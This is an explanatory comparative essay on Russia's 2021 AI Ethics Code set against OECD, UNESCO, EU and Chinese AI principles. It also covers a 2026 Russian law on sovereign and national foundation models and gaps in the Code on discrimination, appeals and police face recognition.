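# The Russian AI Ethics Code compared with OECD, UNESCO, EU and Chinese AI principles

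## The five documents and the principles they share

The Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence (the Code) is a voluntary set of rules for the people and organisations that build, supply or use AI in Russia. Russian companies, universities and research institutes first signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. Its English text, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, covers only civilian AI and only the ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulation leave open.

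Four other documents cover many of the same topics as the Code. The first was the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU Guidelines), by a group of experts advising the European Commission, in April 2019. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, followed in May 2019 (the OECD Principles). China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Chinese Norms) appeared a month before the Code. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation), by UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, appeared four weeks after the Code.

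All five documents are soft law, meaning rules that states or companies agree to follow but that no court enforces. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues, 2021) explains the appeal of soft law. When a new technology spreads through many industries at once, existing rules stop fitting, yet a parliament that legislates before it understands the technology may hold it back. Principles, standards and codes can also be written for a whole industry or for one narrow problem. The report comes from MGIMO, a Moscow university that signed the Code, so it is not a neutral source on soft law's merits. But its figures come from Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, who counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI over two decades. About 90% of them dated from 2016–2019, before the Code, and soft law was most widespread in high-income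 countries, above all the United States and European states.

Soft law can also become binding. After the signing, HSE University in Moscow reported that Ruslan Ibragimov, its director of legal research, who helped develop the Code, expected its provisions to become part of technical standards and legislation.

### How the Code came about

In December 2020 President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI and stressed that the profession and business should help to shape it, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. The AI Alliance, an industry association, drafted the code, working with the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development. HSE University also supplied experts. The Alliance's members included the bank Sber, the internet companies Yandex and VK, the telecoms operator MTS, the oil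 company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, which invests for the state.

At the signing, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that more than 500 experts had taken part and that the drafters had worked through more than 300 proposals (TASS, *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics*, 2021). His figures indicate the size of the consultation, but not how much it changed the text.

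The first signatories from outside the Alliance included the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the Skolkovo Foundation and several universities. The Code is only partly self-regulation. The president asked for it, two government bodies helped to write it, and TASS reported that it was to become part of the federal AI project and the national strategy for the information society.

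Its first section has 23 clauses under six headline principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect the interests and rights of people, collectively and as individuals (clauses 1.1–1.5, on the human-centred approach, autonomy, compliance with the law, non-discrimination and risk assessment).
2. People who create and use AI need to take conscious responsibility for it (2.1–2.9, on matters such as precautions in proportion to risk, avoiding harm, data protection, information security and voluntary certification).
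3. Humans always bear responsibility for the consequences of using an AI system (3.1–3.2).
4. AI belongs where it will benefit people (4.1–4.2).
5. The interests of developing AI stand above the interests of competition (5.1–5.3).
6. Information about the development, capabilities and risks of AI should be as transparent and truthful as possible (6.1–6.2).

The Russian Code's fifth principle is unlike the others. Its clauses are milder than its heading, which could be read as permitting collusion. Developers should compare their systems by uniform methods, which clause 5.1 says is needed for fair competition. They should also keep up their professional skills, warn each other of critical vulnerabilities and make more data available. Article 14 of the Chinese Norms instead forbids using data and platform monopolies to disrupt the market.

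Clause 4.2 is also unusual because it gives "AI actors", the Code's term for everyone involved in the life cycle of an AI system, an ethical duty to stimulate the development of safe and ethical AI. The OECD text assigns the promotion of AI research to governments, in a section separate from the principles.

### The four other texts

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, published a draft of the EU Guidelines in December 2018. It received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements it should meet. After a pilot in the second half of 2019, the group turned these requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers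 and deployers. Neither the requirements nor the checklist is binding. Perov and Golovkov, in *Ethics Documents in the Field of AI. Concepts, Achievements and Problems*, read the Guidelines as a set of criteria for telling trustworthy from untrustworthy AI, which makes them most useful to people who evaluate and certify products.

The OECD Principles are the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia did the groundwork, and the OECD's Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone with a stake in AI and five recommendations for governments, on matters such as research funding and support for displaced workers. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment,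 and the organisation expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions now endorse the Principles. Russia is not an OECD member.

The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Principles apply to generative AI, which produces content. The revision of 3 May 2024 went further:

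- It added language on misinformation and on the misuse of AI systems.
- It introduced a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.
- It made an explicit reference to environmental sustainability.
- It expanded the text on traceability and risk management and moved it under accountability.

Some headings also got longer. Abramova and colleagues listed the second OECD principle in 2021 as "human-centred values and fairness". Its heading now includes the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy. The Code's drafters could have seen only the earlier version.

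China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, a state body, published the Chinese Norms on 25 September 2021. They set out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for individuals and organisations that manage, research, supply or use AI. "Management" here includes making policy and law, so the Norms cover officials, as does the Code, whose list of AI actors includes people who write regulations and standards. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the Norms specify no means of enforcement and no punishments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, provides a full translation in its entry *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The entry labels the Norms as proposed and not yet enacted,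 which seems to conflict with their Article 25, under which they took effect on the day of publication.

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned the UNESCO Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it on 23 November 2021. It is far longer than the Code or the Chinese Norms. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the printed edition, sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, gender and health. It primarily addresses states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but also offers guidance to companies and other AI actors. States apply it voluntarily, but the steps it recommends include legislation where necessary.

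### The principles side by side

The table shows where seven common principles appear in each text. Clause numbers for the Code refer to the first section of the original version, not to the later international version, which drops or generalises most references to Russian law. The numbers for the EU Guidelines follow the Commission's order of the seven requirements, and the OECD column uses the 2024 revision.

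| Principle | Code | OECD Principles | EU Guidelines | Chinese Norms | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred purpose | 1.1: greatest value on individual rights and freedoms | 1.1, 1.2(a): benefit to people and planet; human-centred values | 1, 6: empower people; benefit everyone, including future generations | Art. 3(1): human well-being, with priority for the public interest | Paras 13–16: human dignity and human rights |
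| Fairness | 1.4: check that data and algorithms do not intentionally discriminate | 1.2(a): equality, fairness, social justice | 5: avoid unfair bias; access for all | Arts 3(2), 13: fair sharing of benefits; avoid bias | Paras 28–30: non-discrimination; access to benefits for all |
| Privacy | 2.2, 2.6: responsible use of personal data; compliance with Russian data law | 1.2(a): privacy and data protection | 3: privacy, data quality, legitimate access | Arts 3(3), 11: right to know and consent; lawful handling of data | Paras 32–34: privacy as a right; impact assessments |
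| Security | 2.7: maximum protection against outside interference | 1.4: robust, secure and safe throughout the life cycle | 2: resilience, accuracy, a fallback plan | Arts 12, 17: resilient systems; emergency mechanisms | Para 27: prevent both harm and vulnerability to attack |
| Transparency | 2.5, 6.1: tell users about AI where it affects their rights; credible information | 1.3: disclose use, capabilities and limits | 4: traceability; explanations suited to the audience | Arts 12, 16: tell users that a product contains AI; state its limits | Paras 37–41: inform people about decisions that rely on AI |
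| Human oversight | 3.1: supervision suited to the system's purpose | 1.2(b), 1.4(b): human agency; ability to override | 1: informed human decisions; proper oversight | Art. 3(4): right to withdraw, or to suspend the system, at any time | Paras 35–36: as a rule, no life-and-death decisions by AI |
| Accountability | 3.2: a person or legal entity is always responsible | 1.5: responsibility according to role; traceability | 7: audit and redress | Art. 3(5): humans are ultimately liable | Paras 42–43: liability rests with AI actors; audit, protection of whistle-blowers |

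All five documents address every topic in the table, but the duties under the same heading can differ a good deal. In the AI Alliance text, AI actors "must" obey Russian law (1.3) and "must" keep a system to its stated purpose (4.1). The Code only encourages them to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and only where the system affects users' rights or critical areas of their lives (2.5). Article 16 of the Chinese Norms has neither limit. Perov and Golovkov found a similar difference under transparency. Russian documents concentrate on openness about how people use AI, while foreign ones focus mostly on whether the system itself can be understood.

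The table omits sustainability and care for the environment because the Code barely covers them. The other four texts all include at least one of these among their aims, while the Code mentions the environment only in clause 2.4, as one of the things that AI should not harm.

### Why the lists look alike

Some of the resemblance comes from shared vocabulary. The OECD text defines AI actors as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". The Code, two years later, uses the same term and the same idea of a life cycle, but it lists many examples (developers, customers, data suppliers, operators) and covers only activity in Russia or affecting people there. UNESCO's definition covers anyone involved in at least one stage, including end-users. The Chinese Norms don't use the term, at least in translation, but their division into management, research, supply and use follows the same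 life cycle. Drafters who start from the life cycle tend to arrive at similar duties, such as clean data at the beginning, supervision during use and accountability at the end.

Russia also had political ties to two of the other texts. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Russia belongs to the G20, so it had accepted the substance of the OECD list two years before its own companies signed one. All 193 UNESCO member states, including Russia, adopted the Recommendation, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, and Kaushik (2021) describes the adoption as unanimous. In both cases Russia joined a collective decision, which is weaker evidence of conviction than a commitment it made alone.

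Russian officials advertised the similarity. At the signing, Chernyshenko said that the Code's principles complied with UNESCO's recommendations, HSE University reported. UNESCO adopted its text four weeks later, so he was presumably referring to the draft. Tatyana Matveeva, a senior official in the presidential administration, said that having a code would let Russian developers take their products to international markets with confidence and help the international community to accept them. A code that seemed strange to foreign buyers would have done little to achieve this.

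Two Russian authors, Leushina and Karpov (2022), give the fullest account of the resemblance in *Этика искусственного интеллекта в стандартах и рекомендациях* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence in standards and recommendations"). They found that most of the Code's principles resemble or repeat those of UNESCO. They explain that many standard-setting organisations want to lay a common foundation first, so that each country can later build rules that suit its own values and traditions. A foundation meant for everyone can contain only the most general good wishes. They call the results toothless and think the reason is obvious, since a code of this kind is meant to identify problem areas before binding rules and technical documents are written.

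This fits the record fairly well, as well as Ibragimov's expectation that the Code would feed into later law. Leushina and Karpov are less convincing on what sets the Code apart. They name voluntary certification and the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but all four of the other texts also contain the second. They also supply a useful counterexample to the idea that such documents must converge. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, wrote a standard called P7000 that gives organisations a procedure for identifying their own values and building them into a design, rather than a list of ethical principles. The five texts could have been written this way, but they list principles instead.

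The five documents draw on a list of principles that already existed. Abramova and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which examined 36 sets of AI principles and sorted their contents into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Seven of these themes match the rows of the table above, and the study came out before three of the five texts existed. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, reviewed 200 guidelines from around the world and identified at least 17 recurring principles. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a consensus emerging across the EU, OECD and British texts on almost the same set.

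The same studies also report problems with putting the principles into practice. Perov and Golovkov, who found the documents "largely repetitive", criticize all those they compared for lacking a section on how to apply the principles. Abramova and colleagues recount that a Council of Europe committee had run into this problem by 2020. Transparency was the most common principle in the guidelines the committee studied, but it was unclear whether that meant publishing the source code, disclosing how an algorithm learns, or letting an auditor inspect it.

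## State sovereignty: whose law and whose values

To apply a duty to protect privacy or avoid discrimination, someone must decide what counts as private and which distinctions are unfair. The five documents leave much of this to existing law, but they rely on different bodies of law.

### Where each text finds its law

The Code relies on Russian law. In the AI Alliance text, clause 1.1 of Section 2 lists the Constitution, the National Security Strategy, the National Strategy for the Development of AI and a concept for regulating AI and robotics. Only the Constitution contains a catalogue of rights, and the others are planning documents. The first stated aim of Presidential Decree No. 490, which introduced the AI strategy in October 2019, is to speed up AI development in Russia. The National Security Strategy, adopted in July 2021, less than four months before the Code was signed, has a chapter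 on protecting "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a phrase also used in the 2026 AI law.

Under the Code, international law counts only if it comes from treaties that Russia has ratified and that bear on citizens' rights in the use of information technology. This still covers a lot, including the two main UN human rights covenants, which the Soviet Union ratified in 1973 and which continue to bind Russia. In October 2021 it also covered the European Convention on Human Rights. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine, so the Code's legal basis became narrower without any change to its wording.

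The UNESCO Recommendation starts from international law. Its preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and treaties on refugees, racial discrimination, civil and political rights, economic and social rights, women, children and people with disabilities. It then asks states to apply its principles in accordance with international human rights law. Critics can therefore use the Recommendation to fault a national law. The Code gives them much less room to do so, because clause 1.3 requires AI actors to obey Russian law regardless of its content.

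The EU Guidelines fall somewhere in between. They start from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. They derive four ethical principles from these rights (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and base the seven requirements on those principles. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so courts can enforce the underlying rights even though nobody can enforce the Guidelines. No single member state can rewrite the Charter, but it is still a regional standard, and it is foreign law to a developer in Moscow or Shanghai, just as the Russian Constitution is to a developer in Paris.

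The OECD Principles also mention the Universal Declaration in their preamble, but the more important phrase is in principle 1.2, which says AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. "Democratic values" is a political term, and the OECD text doesn't tie it to any treaty. Russia has accepted the phrase once, when the G20 adopted principles that repeat it in June 2019. The Code came two years later and mentions rights and freedoms but never democracy. It also asks for compliance with the law, which is a duty of companies and individuals. The OECD's term, the rule of law, also restrains the government that makes the laws.

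Article 3(1) of the Chinese Norms lists national or regional ethics alongside the common values of humanity, human rights, and humanity's fundamental interests. It puts the public interest first, but it cites no treaty and gives no rule for conflicts between local ethics and human rights. Article 20 strictly forbids using AI to endanger national security. The Norms are also presented as a way of carrying out China's own AI development plan, which makes them the most similar of the four to the Code. However, neither text protects only the local values of its own country. The Chinese article would apply to the ethics of any country or region, and clause 1.1 of the Code calls for preserving the traditions and foundations of "nations, peoples and ethnic and social groups".

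### The Code in two versions

The international version, published in English as the *AI Ethics Code*, shows how much of the Code depends on Russia. It keeps the six headline principles and the clause numbering, so the edits are easy to trace.

| Clause | Code of 2021 | International version |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Applies where Russian legislation and technical regulation are silent | Applies where national legislation, international rules and technical regulation are silent |
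| 1.3 | AI actors must obey the legislation of the Russian Federation | AI actors must obey "the national legislation" |
| 2.1 | Forecasts for major decisions take national priorities into account | Keeps the forecasts, drops national priorities |
| 4.2 | AI actors encourage safe and ethical AI, "taking into account national priorities" | Drops national priorities |
| 5.3 | A "national school" of AI development, with national repositories, tools and frameworks; Russian investors and research centres | An "international school", with open international frameworks; investors and research centres of any country |
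| Section 2, 1.1 | The Russian Constitution, legislation and strategies; treaties that Russia has ratified | The national legislation of the AI actors; international treaties |
| Section 2, 1.2 | Terms follow legal acts, strategic planning documents and technical regulation | Terms follow international legal acts and technical regulations |
| Section 2, 1.3 | AI actors, including foreign ones, active in Russia or affecting people there | Anyone involved in the life cycle of an AI system |

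Clauses 2.6, 2.8 and 3.2, on personal data, certification and legal responsibility, also refer to "national" law where the original has Russian law. The duty to obey the state remains, but these clauses no longer name Russia. Under the new wording, each developer would follow the law of its own country, so a Kazakh developer would follow Kazakh law. For a company that works in several countries, however, "the national legislation of the AI Actors" doesn't settle which country's law applies to a given product. The original avoided this problem with its territorial rule.

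The later text covers treaties more broadly but more vaguely. It drops the condition that Russia must have ratified them but doesn't name any, so a signatory could not tell from the text whether the UN covenants applied to its work.

Clause 5.3 changes the most when the adjectives "Russian" and "national" are removed. In the original, Russian developers should help build national code libraries and tools with money from Russian investors, which amounts to industrial policy. Without the adjectives, nearly the same list reads as an ordinary call for open science.

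The wording of the clause on traditions is almost unchanged, as is the sentence that places the use of strong AI under state control. Clause 2.1 still calls for examining, before major decisions, how society's values and culture might change. The *AI Ethics Code* does not explain the edits, but whoever made them evidently did not consider state control or the protection of traditions peculiar to Russia.

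They had some grounds for this. Paragraph 46 of the UNESCO Recommendation calls for respect for national sovereignty in the use of data, and accepts that states can regulate data generated within or passing through their territories. The Recommendation also lets each state apply its provisions in line with its own constitutional practice, and encourages the use of AI to preserve cultural heritage and endangered languages. Unlike the Code, however, it requires states to regulate data in compliance with international law and to base data protection on respect for the right to privacy. Paragraph 46 also covers only data, so it gives no obvious support for rules on who may own a model or which values its answers should reflect. Russia has since legislated on both.

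### The 2026 law

On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI technologies. Its stated aims include the state's technological independence and the security of the individual and society, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported. An earlier draft would have regulated the whole AI market. According to the law firm Denuo's briefing *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential council on civil law objected that parts of that draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The draft's ban on cross-border AI solutions and its liability provisions were then dropped.

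The final law deals only with large foundation models. According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, the law defines these as models that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level, suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. They must also have at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is a low threshold for a current language model.

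The law creates two privileged classes of model, sovereign and national, and some conditions apply to both. The developer must be a Russian legal entity in which the Russian state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half of the votes. The model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. It must also have confirmation that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Denuo points out that the ownership rule allows joint ventures with a minority foreign partner.

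A sovereign model must be Russian throughout. Its developer controls every stage of its life cycle and must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components, even a complete foreign model, if they carry an open-source licence. Denuo mentions Qwen and DeepSeek, two Chinese model families that many businesses already build on. The Russian developer must still determine the essential characteristics of the resulting model.

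Developers of models in both classes can train on copyrighted works free of charge if they obtained the copies lawfully or the works are openly available, and they get access to certain state data. Other developers may need a contract with each rights holder, according to Linux.org.ru, a Russian site for software users. The law also lets the government decide where only sovereign and national models may operate. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes this power as covering government information systems and other sensitive sectors. In late November 2026, the Digital Development Ministry named four areas where it wants to make Russian AI compulsory, according to the news site SecurityLab.

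The law applies in stages:

- **1 September 2026:** the general framework and the definitions took effect, including a basic definition of AI.
- **1 March 2027:** the rules on sovereign and national models follow, together with the duties of their developers, content labelling and the copyright exception.
- **1 September 2032:** the exemption for existing systems ends. Until then it covers them only if they process and store their data in Russia.

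### Testing a model's values

The law does not explain how to test a model for traditional values. Linux.org.ru considered this requirement the law's strangest provision, since it ultimately means confirming the values of a set of numbers, the model's weights. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists such values, including life, dignity and human rights, but also patriotism, service to the fatherland, the strong family, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Few of these can easily be turned into a test question with one correct answer.

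The ministry published draft rules for public discussion in late November 2026. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, set out the proposed procedure:

1. A laboratory checks the model against the law and what the ministry calls the "cultural context". The ministry proposes the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences.
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which examines the documents and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
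3. A government commission on digital development decides, on a proposal from its subcommission on AI.
4. The ministry enters the model in a register, which should be open to the public.

The ministry describes the laboratory as independent, but it belongs to the state academy and the federal budget would fund the tests, as the exiled Russian channel TV Rain found in the draft. Developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that the servers are in Russia and give the laboratory unlimited access to the model's API. The laboratory would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other neural networks as graders, so it would assess the model's output but not its weights.

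Under the draft, the laboratory would also update and publish its test questions, at most once a year. This would give developers some idea of what the state expects. They could also train a model to pass the published questions, and the state would then learn less from a pass about how the model answers other questions.

Putin has defended the check by arguing that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests those values to its users, so Russia must control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models. The premise is reasonable, since a model's answers depend on its training data and its developer's choices. But the national class is hard to reconcile with this argument. If a Russian company builds on Qwen, a Chinese company has already made many of those choices, and the state has to rely on further training and the test to correct or detect whatever it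 dislikes. Only the sovereign class addresses the concern at its source, by requiring developers to train a large model from scratch.

In August 2026 the business radio station BFM, citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, reported that the check would be voluntary and that passing it would give access to state support and public procurement. But a company that wants to sell to a ministry will have little choice once the government limits its systems to approved models, and the copyright exception gives other companies a strong incentive to apply. Clause 2.8 of the Code also offered voluntary certification, but AI actors could set it up themselves. Under the new procedure, the government decides and the security agencies have a say.

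### What remains for the Code

The Code applies only where legislation does not, so each new law can reduce its scope. Section 2, clause 1.2 also ties the Code's terms to the applicable legal acts, so the new law's definition of AI has presumably applied to the Code since 1 September 2026.

More requirements will take effect on 1 March 2027, mainly for developers of sovereign and national models. They will have to take security measures, which clause 2.7 already recommends, and write operating rules with restrictions on use, which overlap with the duty in clause 4.1 to keep a system to its stated purpose. They must also keep technical documentation of the model's limitations. This covers part of clause 6.1, but the documentation is for people who assess the model's safety, whereas clause 6.1 is meant to inform users. The state's check covers part of clauses 1.1 (traditions), 1.3 (legality)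 and 2.8 (certification). Access to state data serves one of the aims of clause 5.3.

The law has less effect on clause 2.5, which encourages AI actors to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Xinhua reported that the law requires labels on audio and visual content from large models. Both law firms give more detailed accounts, in which the person who makes the content may choose to label it and the platform must make this possible. Pepeliaev Group adds that this duty applies only to platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day. Neither firm mentions a duty to tell users that a chatbot is a machine.

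By a rough count, the law touches on eight of the 23 clauses in the Code's first section, most of them only for developers who seek one of the two statuses. Ibragimov expected the Code to overlap with legislation, and the overlap is clearest on domestic development and traditional values. Non-discrimination (1.4), human supervision (3.1) and the assignment of responsibility within a system's life cycle (3.2) are still covered mainly by the Code and older general laws. According to Linux.org.ru, the new law's article on liability provides only a framework, and other acts will have to supply the details.

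The Code also still applies to systems below the threshold of one billion parameters. Denuo's examples include recommendation systems, computer vision and traditional machine learning. Many systems that sort job applicants or score borrowers are of this kind, and they raise the discrimination questions that clause 1.4 addresses.

Policing is another gap. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Russia's AI integration in criminal justice* notes that the law leaves state security, policing and counterterrorism to later federal laws or presidential acts. Since the Code excludes only military uses, its recommendations still formally cover a police force's face-recognition system, at least until one of those laws or acts appears. The boundary may also move soon for large models. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, reports that when it passed the law on 8 July 2026, its chairman, Vyacheslav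 Volodin, said deputies must return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

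## Human rights and safety: what each text protects

Russia's 2026 law leaves credit scoring and police face recognition largely to the Code and older legislation. The exact wording of the Code's clauses matters in both areas because a system's output can lead to a refused loan or an arrest. Savvina (2025), in *Ethical codes of AI development and use*, writes that the Code does not mention human rights as such. This is wrong, since clause 1.1 gives individual rights and freedoms "the greatest value" and under clause 1.5 AI actors should assess a system's effect on them, although there are gaps in the Code's more specific clauses.

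### Discrimination without intent

Under clause 1.4, AI actors should check that their algorithms, data and methods "do not intentionally discriminate". The clause also encourages them to develop tools that detect and prevent discrimination by race, gender, political views, age, social status and other traits. It exempts rules that an AI actor has "explicitly declared" for different groups of users, even if those traits define the groups. The word "intentionally" also appears in the Russian text of the Code and in the international version, so it is not a translation error.

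Suppose a bank trains a lending model on its past loans, and the model treats unbroken employment as a sign of reliability. The bank doesn't intend to disadvantage women who have taken parental leave, but they get lower scores even though they repay as often as other customers.

The bank has met its main duty under clause 1.4, because it did not intend the result. The encouragement to look for discrimination doesn't mention intent, so a bank that followed it might find the problem. Clause 2.3 could also apply, but only once the bank could reasonably foresee the effect and if the effect counts as "morally unacceptable".

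The exception for declared rules is broader. It covers harmless rules, such as a children's mode or a student discount, but a rule needs no good justification to qualify. A bank that openly announced stricter criteria for women would not be discriminating under the Code. Russian law might still forbid this, and clause 1.3 requires the bank to obey the law.

All four of the other texts would fault the bank's model:

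- **OECD Principles:** AI actors should respect "non-discrimination and equality", whatever their intentions, and manage the risk of "harmful bias".
- **EU Guidelines:** these warn that historic bias in data can lead to unintended discrimination. The online summary *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that their principle on preventing harm covers unintentional harm as well.
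- **Chinese Norms:** Article 13 tells developers to "avoid potential data and algorithmic bias", although they need only "strive" for non-discrimination.
- **UNESCO Recommendation:** AI actors should make all reasonable efforts to avoid "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes", and victims should have an effective remedy.

The example is easy to judge because the women repay as often as everyone else. If they repaid slightly less often, the bank could defend its model as accurate, and none of the five texts sets out when accuracy justifies unequal results.

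### Notice, reasons and a way to appeal

A customer who is refused a loan because of an AI model's output might want to know that the bank used AI, why it refused the loan and how to challenge the decision. The texts differ more on these points than on discrimination.

| Text | Notice that AI was used | Reasons for the decision | A way to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Encouraged, where the interaction affects users' "rights and critical areas of their lives" (2.5) | None; only general information about the system (6.1) | None |
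| OECD Principles | Yes, for people who interact with AI | The factors or logic behind the result, "where feasible and useful" | Information that enables people to "challenge its output" |
| EU Guidelines | Yes, for people who interact with AI | A suitable explanation, if the system significantly affects people's lives | A right to "contest and seek effective redress" |
| Chinese Norms | Users should be "clearly informed" that a product or service uses AI (Art. 16) | None for individuals; "interpretability" is a design goal (Art. 12) | None, but suppliers should prepare compensation plans (Art. 17) |
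| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes, even if AI only informed the decision | Access to the reasons for decisions that affect rights | Review by a staff member who can correct the decision |

Clause 2.5 of the Russian Code would not cover many borrowers because it applies only to "interactions" with an AI system. If a clerk enters the application and reads the score from a screen, the borrower has not interacted with the model. The UNESCO and Chinese texts would still require the bank to tell the borrower about the model. However, clause 2.5 also says users should be able to end an interaction when they wish, a right that the OECD Principles do not include.

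The Russian text does not use the word "explainability" or any equivalent. Clause 3.1 calls for transparency in how people use AI, and clause 6.1 calls for credible information about a system's benefits, harms and limits. A bank could follow both clauses without telling customers why it refused them a loan. The omission is odd because the national AI strategy of 2019, which the Code lists as part of its legal basis, includes explainability in its principle of transparency.

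Existing law may be one reason the Code has no appeal route. Article 16 of Russia's personal data law restricts decisions with legal consequences that rest solely on automated processing. It also lets people object to such decisions and gives the operator 30 days to consider an objection. Since the Code applies only to matters that legislation does not cover, repeating these protections may have seemed unnecessary. But the article does not cover decisions that a clerk formally approves after reading a model's score, and the Code could have provided an appeal route for these. The 2019 OECD text already offered a model by providing for challenges to an AI system's outcome, and the G20 principles, which Russia accepted, repeated that provision.

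Neither the Code nor the Chinese Norms mention democracy. The EU Guidelines ask developers to consider a system's effect on democratic processes, including elections. The Code has no equivalent, and its closest provision is clause 1.4, which lists political views among the grounds of discrimination.

### Surveillance and the Moscow metro

The UNESCO Recommendation states that AI systems should not serve "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*). Russia and China both took part in adopting the Recommendation, but neither the Code nor the Chinese Norms contains a similar provision. The Norms do prohibit officials from misusing their power to infringe people's rights (Article 7). The OECD Principles protect privacy without mentioning surveillance. The EU Guidelines treat tracking individuals and scoring citizens as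 critical concerns but do not ban them completely.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at a metro station a week after his protest. By his account, they told him that face-recognition cameras had identified him.

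A Moscow court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283. People in Russia can usually demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, but the court classed the cardboard figure as a "quickly (de)assembled object", and protesting with one requires notice.

The European Court ruled unanimously in July 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The Court's notice, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), describes the processing of his data as "particularly intrusive". *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, calls this the Court's first judgment on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights.

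The judges objected to the use of face recognition against a peaceful protester over a minor offence, not to the technology in general. They also had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law, which appeared to let police process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings. The government pointed to no rules on authorisation, storage, supervision or remedies. It did not answer the Court's question about whether police had used face recognition, and Russian law did not require police to record its use. The judges inferred that police had used it from the speed of the identification and the government's reliance on a decree about cameras in the metro.

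These events took place two years before the Code, so they can't show that anyone broke it, but they are a useful test of its wording. Most of its clauses would have done little for Glukhin:

- Clause 1.3 requires compliance with Russian law, and the European Court accepted that the police measures had a basis in that law.
- Clause 2.5 protects users, and a passenger who walks past a camera is not a user.
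- Clause 1.5 encourages an assessment of the system's effect on human rights but doesn't say what should follow from a bad result.

Clause 3.1, which suggests recording significant human decisions or keeping a log of the system's operation, would have been more relevant. A log could have shown whether police used face recognition, although the Code gives the person concerned no right to see the log.

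The UNESCO text supports a stronger argument against the cameras. According to the European Court of Human Rights, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 CCTV cameras had live face recognition by September 2020, and a network of that size looks like mass surveillance. But the Recommendation doesn't define the term, and a government could reply that it searches only for particular people. The court's judgment, which became final in October 2023, is binding in principle, but under a Russian law of June 2022 the authorities do not carry out judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022.

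### Deliberate, foreseeable and accidental harm

Intent also matters in the Code's clauses on safety. Under Clause 2.4, AI actors should not allow the use of AI "for the purpose of causing harm" to life, health, property or the environment. The clause also rules out any use of a system capable of "purposefully" causing such harm. Clause 2.3 covers harm that an AI actor "can reasonably assume" will occur. The actor should take measures to prevent or limit the consequences if they would be morally unacceptable.

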